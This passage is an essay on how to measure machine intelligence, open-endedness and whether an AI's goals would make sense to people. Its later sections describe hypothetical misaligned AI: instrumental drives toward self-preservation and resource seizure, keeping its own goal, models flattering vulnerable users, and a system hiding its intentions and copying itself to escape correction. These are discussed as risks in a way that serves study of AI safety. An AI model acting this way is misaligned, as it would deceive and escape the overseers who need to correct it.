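Chollet accepts that a very different kind of intelligence could exist and have value, but he thinks that for now people can meaningfully assess only human-relevant tasks. This seems too strong, because researchers can easily write a game that nobody cares about and reliably measure how quickly a system learns it, though they might have no reason to care about the result.

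Others question whether efficiency is the right thing to measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, treats learning skills efficiently as a sign of intelligence but expresses doubt that it covers everything people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter give the example of a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. But this example concerns efficient use of brainpower, while Chollet's formula concerns efficient use of information. An agent that learns quickly from its observations also does better on Legg and Hutter's measure.

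### Large models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat large models primarily as intelligent agents. It describes them as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and compares them to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on the paper, calls it a "category error" to think that large models will grow into agents with motives of their own.

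If a model is like a library, its value depends on both its writers and its readers. A library full of books that no one could read would not impress anyone. By the same reasoning, a model's abilities are meaningful only if they help people learn from or cooperate with one another.

The comparison suits a chatbot, which learned from human writing and answers in human language. It is harder to apply to an AI system that proves a new theorem. Farrell and colleagues could reply that markets also produce new information, since a price can reflect the knowledge of thousands of traders even if none of them could have worked it out alone. But a price still draws on what the traders know, while AlphaZero learned chess without any human knowledge of strategy. This view therefore largely doesn't cover a system trained without human data until people start to learn from it, as the grandmasters did.

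### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that a superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, which means that it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to an observer, such as designs, proofs or ways of playing a game. An observer who has seen the first *t* products tries to predict product *T*, and ℓ(*t*, *T*) is the size of the error. E is the average over anything that depends on chance.

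- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later product *T*′ for which E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Someone who stopped watching at *t* would always find a harder product to predict further on.
- **Learnability:** whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the products makes the later ones easier to predict.

Simple formulas for the error show how the conditions work:

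| Products | Average error | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, once the observer knows the odds | Always 1 | No | No longer |
| Repeating pattern, once the observer has spotted it | Always 0 | No | No longer |
| Superhuman system that people can learn from | *T* − *t* | Yes | Yes |
| Superhuman system that people stop learning from after ten products | *T* − *t* up to *t* = 10, then *T* − 10 | Yes | Only up to the tenth |

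An observer of random noise can learn how often each value appears, but nothing more that would help predict the next one. The noise fails the test of novelty because it never becomes less predictable. Hughes and colleagues also describe a noisy television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Each change may surprise the observer, who can learn nothing about the next channel from the earlier ones. An observer of a repeating pattern soon has nothing left to learn.

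The last two rows of the table could describe the same system as seen by two different observers. AlphaGo was open-ended to strong players during its training because its moves surprised them, they could improve by studying it, and it kept finding strategies that beat people who had studied it. An average player would eventually have stopped learning from it, and a perfect player would never have found it novel. Hughes and colleagues add that an open-ended system can still miss simple ideas, as Go programs did when they lost to opponents who used an encirclement strategy.

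Hughes and colleagues suggest that people will find superhuman intelligence interesting only as far as they can learn to understand it. They also want people to be able to supervise such a system, so they recommend designs that explain or teach its discoveries. Better teaching could make a system open-ended to people without changing what it discovers.

Prediction is only a rough substitute for understanding, though. A chess player might learn to guess that AlphaZero will advance a particular pawn without knowing why the move is good. The result also depends on what the observer tries to predict. A research student reading a series of physics papers wants to anticipate their methods rather than their fonts. Hughes and colleagues' definition leaves this choice to the observer and treats it as the observer's view of what is interesting.

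### Language models as judges of what is interesting

A system that chooses its own tasks can get stuck on ones that it can learn but that lead nowhere, such as endlessly rearranging cutlery. Researchers had tried to prevent this with formulas for novelty, but systems can satisfy a formula with trivial variations. No person could look through millions of possible tasks to find the interesting ones, so *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to pick them out, since it has learned from a great deal of writing about what people find interesting or boring.

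Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting the same material several times, and 1,023 that were too hard to learn. They then compared three ways of choosing what to practise, and counted a task as learned if the system succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time:

- With random choice, the system learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks.
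- When it favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing, it learned 9.
- When GPT-3 also cut the weight of tasks it considered boring to a thousandth, the system learned 14.

The system learned 82 tasks of all kinds with GPT-3's help, compared with 55 without it, even though it spent less time practising the boring ones. It probably learned skills from the interesting tasks that it could also use on the others.

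However, the researchers had decided which tasks were interesting and gave GPT-3 examples of how to choose. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply the researchers' idea of what is boring. In the main test, the boring tasks were simple repetition. Zhang and colleagues got similar results when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks in different words. A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a model to invent tasks and write the code for their environments. A model then compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and decides whether it is novel, surprising or worthwhile.

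Both systems bring back human grounding in the choice of task, while the learner can still master each task by trial and error. The learner is therefore less likely to become very good at something people find pointless. But a judge trained on human writing reflects only what people have already found interesting, so it may reject a task whose value nobody has seen yet.

### A game that nobody plays

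A system could invent a board game and practise against itself until it beats every other program. The rules might take up 2,000 bits, about 250 characters of text, and a simple program could tell who has won. No person would play the game, and nobody could follow the system's play even after months of lessons.

In the formula for universal intelligence, the game's weight would be 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, a decimal with more than 600 zeros before its first nonzero digit. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of up to 100 bits determine almost all of an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Mastering the game would therefore add practically nothing to the score. Chess would count for just as little if its rules took up 2,000 bits, however many people love it. The system could still score highly if its way of learning worked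 in many simple environments, or if somebody chose a reference machine with a one-bit program for the game, which would give the game a weight of a half.

Under Chollet's measure of human-like intelligence, the system gets no credit for learning the game, however quickly, because the game has no value to people. To find out whether the system is intelligent in his sense, researchers would have to measure how efficiently it learns tasks that people care about. On the cultural-technology view, the system has nothing to offer because it doesn't pass on anyone's knowledge.

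The system is not open-ended to people, because its new strategies surprise them and watching more games doesn't help them predict its play. It might be open-ended to another program that could learn from its play. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, as AlphaGo was in a sense when it learned from playing against itself. If the system reached perfect play, it would have no new strategies to find and would stop being open-ended even to itself.

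Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligent". Everyone could accept that the system wins its game, that it took a certain number of games to learn, and that it has taught people nothing. They would disagree less if they reported those facts separately and stopped arguing about the word. Chollet does not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one.

Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Hughes and colleagues would still disagree about what deserves to be built. If a laboratory could afford only one large project, Legg and Hutter might choose a system that learns well in as many environments as possible, because they write that their goal is to build "powerful and flexible machines". Chollet wants researchers to aim for human-like intelligence, while Hughes and colleagues want systems to make discoveries that people can understand and benefit from. The laboratory could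 learn from more measurements which project was likely to succeed, but the choice also depends on what people want from AI and on whether a system's own ends could have any value.

### Useful without being understood

People have often used things that they could not explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but researchers did not find out how it relieves pain until 1971. Before then, patients knew that their headaches had gone, but nobody could explain why. Engineers are in a similar position with the radio chips that AI designed at Princeton.

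Hughes and colleagues call understanding a core problem in making open-ended systems useful. Legg and Hutter hold that, for practical purposes, all that matters is how well something works, which is a strong objection to making understanding a condition of usefulness.

But people understood what aspirin was for and could tell whether it had worked. Neither the invented game nor winning at it serves any purpose for them. Suppose an engineer discovers that each position in the game corresponds to a list of deliveries, and that the winning moves give short routes for the vans. A company could use the system to save fuel, although nobody could follow its play any better than before. On Chollet's measure, the skill would now have some value. The system's universal intelligence would be unchanged, and people still could not learn from its strategies. The system would have become useful because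 it now served an end people cared about, and they could check the results by measuring the routes.

Checking results can miss rare problems. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has less than a 10 per cent chance of including one such case (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). Doctors who know how the drug works may have a better idea of which patients it could harm. A delivery company can manage without an explanation of how its routes were chosen, because a bad route wastes some fuel and the driver will probably notice. People have more reason to insist on an explanation when a system's mistakes would be rare, severe or slow to appear.

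## Whether the aims of such a system would make sense to people

In the delivery example, people choose the goal and the machine reaches it by a method they cannot follow. A system could also take steps that anyone can follow towards a goal whose point nobody can see.

### Any goal at almost any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is usually an intermediate goal, because people want it for what it can buy. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis were intelligence and the other were goals, a possible agent could sit at nearly any point.

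Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He argues that an AI could be very intelligent in this sense and aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate more digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

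Some philosophers think certain goals are irrational however well someone pursues them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, but argues that the man could still plan brilliantly, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

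The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an AI could have. In *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, Stuart Armstrong argues that if people can build an AI with human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people use this modest claim to suggest a much stronger one, that hostile AI is likely. Even if a broad range of goals is possible, most of the AI systems people build may have similar goals. To find out which goals are likely, people have to look at how developers train AI systems.

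### Familiar means to a senseless end

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would share certain "basic drives" unless something counteracted them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) retell one of his examples in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. A computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible develops further goals that nobody gave it. It seeks more computing power to play better, electricity to keep running, and its own survival because it cannot play if it no longer exists.

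Bostrom lists five intermediate goals that would help with almost any final goal:

- **Survival:** an agent that still exists can do more for its goal.
- **Keeping the same final goal:** if the goal changes, the agent will later work for something else.
- **Greater intelligence:** better reasoning leads to better plans.
- **Better technology:** the agent gets more from the same materials.
- **More resources:** it can build more, and protect what it has built.

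Even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek a lot of resources. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 32 paperclips, and after making them it estimates a 1 per cent chance that it made a mistake. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so an AI with no other use for its time or materials would keep checking and keep acquiring equipment to check with.

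These goals are not universal. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to know more itself. An agent may even change its final goal, for example if others will only make deals with agents that value keeping promises. But where the argument applies, a system's means could be familiar even if its ends are strange. A paperclip maker that bought steelworks, guarded its power supply and got rid of its rivals would be doing what companies and empires have often done. People could understand its strategy and still see no point in making the paperclips.

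| | People see a point in the end | People see no point in the end |
|---|---|---|
| People can follow the means | A chess program with hand-written rules | A paperclip maker that buys steelworks |
| People cannot follow the means | AlphaZero | A program that masters a board game nobody plays |

Bostrom adds that people could predict which intermediate goals a superintelligence would pursue, but not how it would pursue them. It might use physical effects that nobody has discovered yet, so its methods could be strange too.

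Shared intermediate goals also make the final goal harder to detect. Suppose observers think a system is equally likely to be working on a cure for cancer or on paperclips, and that it would have a 95 per cent chance of buying more computers in either case. When it does buy them, the two goals remain equally likely. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers cannot identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, and here observers lack even the evidence they would ordinarily use in practice. The difference might become visible only once the system had all the computers it needed.

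### Preferences that nobody chose

Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that only calculates digits of pi than one with human values. This might be true if programmers wrote goals directly into the code. Developers today instead train a network to get a high score, and nobody writes down the finished system's goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this kind of optimisation produces preferences nobody chose. They compare it to natural selection in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A squirrel would need a sophisticated brain to store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and have descendants. An urge to hide nuts could evolve much more easily, and squirrels that had it survived more winters. Beavers have a similar shortcut. In experiments, they plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored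 visible leaks that researchers had made silent.

Human tastes have the same kind of history. Sweet food used to be a good source of calories, so people evolved to like sweetness. Now that they can manufacture sweets, the foods they like best are often bad for them.

Language models may have acquired a comparable urge to flatter. Training often rewarded flattery, and models have continued to flatter users at risk of psychosis, whom flattery can harm. Helping people and getting them to call an answer helpful were aims that fitted the training data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with many such preferences, which would seem pointless and alien to people. They think human extinction would be a side effect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the research institute Yudkowsky founded, similarly calls it "very likely" that superintelligent AI would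 pursue the wrong goals.

The animal examples are good evidence that selecting for one outcome can produce a desire for something else. They are weaker evidence that the desire will seem alien, since anyone can understand a taste for sugar. Flattery is also a familiar human vice, but it earned a reward only because people were scoring the answers. In training without people, a system's preferences would depend on whatever else happened to correlate with high scores.

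Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching charging stations, and every station in its training is yellow. A robot that seeks electricity and one that seeks yellow things would earn the same score. Outside the laboratory, the second robot might start collecting lemons. Engineers could work out why from its training, but collecting lemons would still serve no purpose.

### Letting people adjust the reward

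Silver and Sutton propose that people correct a system's aims while it is still learning. A separate neural network would calculate the reward from measurements of the world and from the system's interactions with its user. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The network would then adjust how it combines them based on how satisfied the user is.

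Suppose the network first gives steps and sleep equal weight. A hard exercise plan that scores 90 for steps and 30 for sleep earns a reward of 60. A gentler plan that scores 50 for steps and 60 for sleep earns 55, so the system recommends the hard plan. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network changes the weights to 0.2 for steps and 0.8 for sleep. The hard plan now earns 42 and the gentler plan earns 58.

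In this way, a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone games the system. They accept that neither process guarantees a perfect match with what people want.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", a paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes training AI to maximise an adjustable mixture of measures such as heart rate, company profits and exam results. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI safety, agrees with the paper that the most capable AI will learn mainly from its own experience, but thinks the proposal would fail because these measures reflect what people want only imperfectly. A sufficiently capable system might maximise a fitness score by forcing its user to exercise. Adjusting the mixture does not help if every available measure, and every mixture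 of them, leads to something terrible when a system pursues it hard enough.

Correcting such a system also requires people to be able to step in. Byrnes expects a system that plans well to prepare in advance for programmers who might change its reward. It could hide its intentions until they were unable to stop it. If it copied itself to other computers, objecting afterwards would be too late. Under Bostrom's argument about keeping the same final goal, such a system would have a reason to do these things.

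Byrnes accepts that developers can correct AI systems by trial and error now and will be able to for some time. Success with the next few generations would therefore not settle the disagreement. He also thinks a safe reward probably exists, though nobody has found one.

Byrnes's argument implies that human data helps shape a system's aims as well as its methods. A language model that imitates human writing picks up some ordinary kindness. A system that learns only from rewards can learn to predict when people will be kind to one another without acquiring any reason to be kind itself. Most people have such a reason because of their social instincts, and nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent into a reward. If Byrnes is right, a system that learned without human examples would be more likely to have aims that people found pointless or cruel, even if people had chosen the measurements behind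 its reward.

### Whether an intelligent system would judge its own ends

A sufficiently intelligent system might notice that its goal was pointless. Müller and Cannon argue that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two different senses. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. The prediction that AI will escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including reconsidering what they want. For instance, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

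Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual argument, it could realise that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that it could not win if someone turned it off. But it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this limit arbitrary, because a program that can think about banks and power supplies should be able to think about its goal too. A program that could think only about the board would be no threat to anyone.

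Olle Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that being able to consider an idea is different from accepting it. A superintelligence could ask whether Go was worth playing, but it would judge the answer by the goal it already had. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers switching to protecting ecosystems. It expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its present goal and a thousand if it switches, so it keeps the goal.

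Häggström describes a case in which an AI built to make paperclips would change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. The more powerful AI offers in return to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker accepts, because this is the best available deal for paperclips.

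His reply would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that they are all true. Bostrom answers that a system might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths and still plan extremely well.

Even a system that followed the true morality might not do what people hoped. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considers what would follow if the right thing to do were to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then rearrange all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever form produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for people as a compromise.

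Häggström's reply works best for a system with one clear final goal. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training is more likely to produce many preferences, some of which conflict. Müller and Cannon point out that conflicts between goals often make people reconsider them. A system with conflicting preferences might therefore revise its aims, but this is no reason to expect it to adopt aims that people share.

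### Purposeless to whom

People who call an aim pointless are judging it by what they themselves care about. They may see no point in collecting bottle tops, but the collector enjoys it, and that is a reason not to throw the collection away. Whether an AI system's aims could matter in this way depends partly on whether it has experiences.

In his 2016 essay *Conscious exotica*, Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, uses the title phrase for beings that are conscious but extremely different from anything in Earth's biology. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he considers how people might come to recognise such a being. Following Wittgenstein, he thinks the word "conscious" gets its meaning from the way people live together in a shared world. To apply it to something exotic, people would have to find a way to meet it, interact with it and see purpose in what it does.

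A patient diver can meet an octopus. Divers' accounts and scientific studies have changed how people treat octopuses, and in 2022 the UK passed a law recognising them as sentient. Shanahan's harder example is a plain white cube from an alien civilisation. Scientists discover that its changes in temperature are a computation. Part of the computation simulates a world of objects, and another part controls one of those objects. Engineers then add an object they can control, so that a person can meet whatever is inside the cube. People could then start to form a view on whether it was conscious, though the meeting would not prove that it was.

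Some behaviour might stay unintelligible however hard people tried to understand it. Shanahan thinks the word "conscious" would then not apply, and that there would be no hidden fact for people to have missed. His 2025 paper, *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, maps minds by their likeness to humans and their capacity for consciousness. It places completely inscrutable things beside a brick, however complex they are. Chatbots sit at the edge of the map's empty region because they use language as people do but have no body in the world people share.

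In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees with Shanahan. He holds that there is a fact about whether something is conscious, and that social agreement does not determine it. If Seth is right, an inscrutable system might care about its ends without anyone ever knowing, a possibility that makes no sense on Shanahan's view.

The paperclip maker is an easier case than the cube or a chatbot. If it controls machines in the physical world, people can watch it gather steel and avoid danger, and recognise these actions as purposeful. They could still ask whether it was conscious, even though its final goal is strange. People would find it much harder to recognise purpose in a system that had only ever manipulated formal proofs.

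### Achievement with nobody to enjoy it

Shanahan doubts that general intelligence requires consciousness. In a talk, *The Space of Possible Minds*, he suggests that a machine could have some of the features of consciousness that go together in people without having the others. An AI might be aware of its surroundings, for example, but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took the idea further by imagining a society with structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nothing is conscious and nothing has a welfare that matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". A commentary at Slate Star Codex Abridged connects this picture with economic competition. Love, art and hobbies are often not the most productive use of anyone's time, and the worry is that consciousness may not be either. Competition could then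 favour systems without it. That would follow only if consciousness put a system at some disadvantage and the system could do the same work without it, and nobody has shown either.

Two paperclip makers could behave identically even if one enjoyed making paperclips and the other felt nothing. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes sentience, the capacity to feel, from sapience, which involves intelligence and agency. Sentience is a reason to care about a being's welfare, while sapience alone might justify a different kind of moral consideration, or none at all.

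The first machine's enjoyment is a reason to care what happens to it, but it doesn't make the paperclips more useful, and people's welfare would still count against letting the machine take their steel. The second machine's success benefits nobody if there are already more paperclips than people can use. In that case, calling its goal purposeless would not just be human prejudice, though someone who thinks agency matters even without feeling might still disagree.

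Nobody knows which kind of machine developers would build. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* finds no good evidence that present technology is conscious but does not rule it out for future systems. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects people to make thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone can settle the question. Watching the two paperclip makers would not help us tell them apart, because they do the same things. Shanahan would say that if their internal mechanisms were also identical, there would be no further difference to find.
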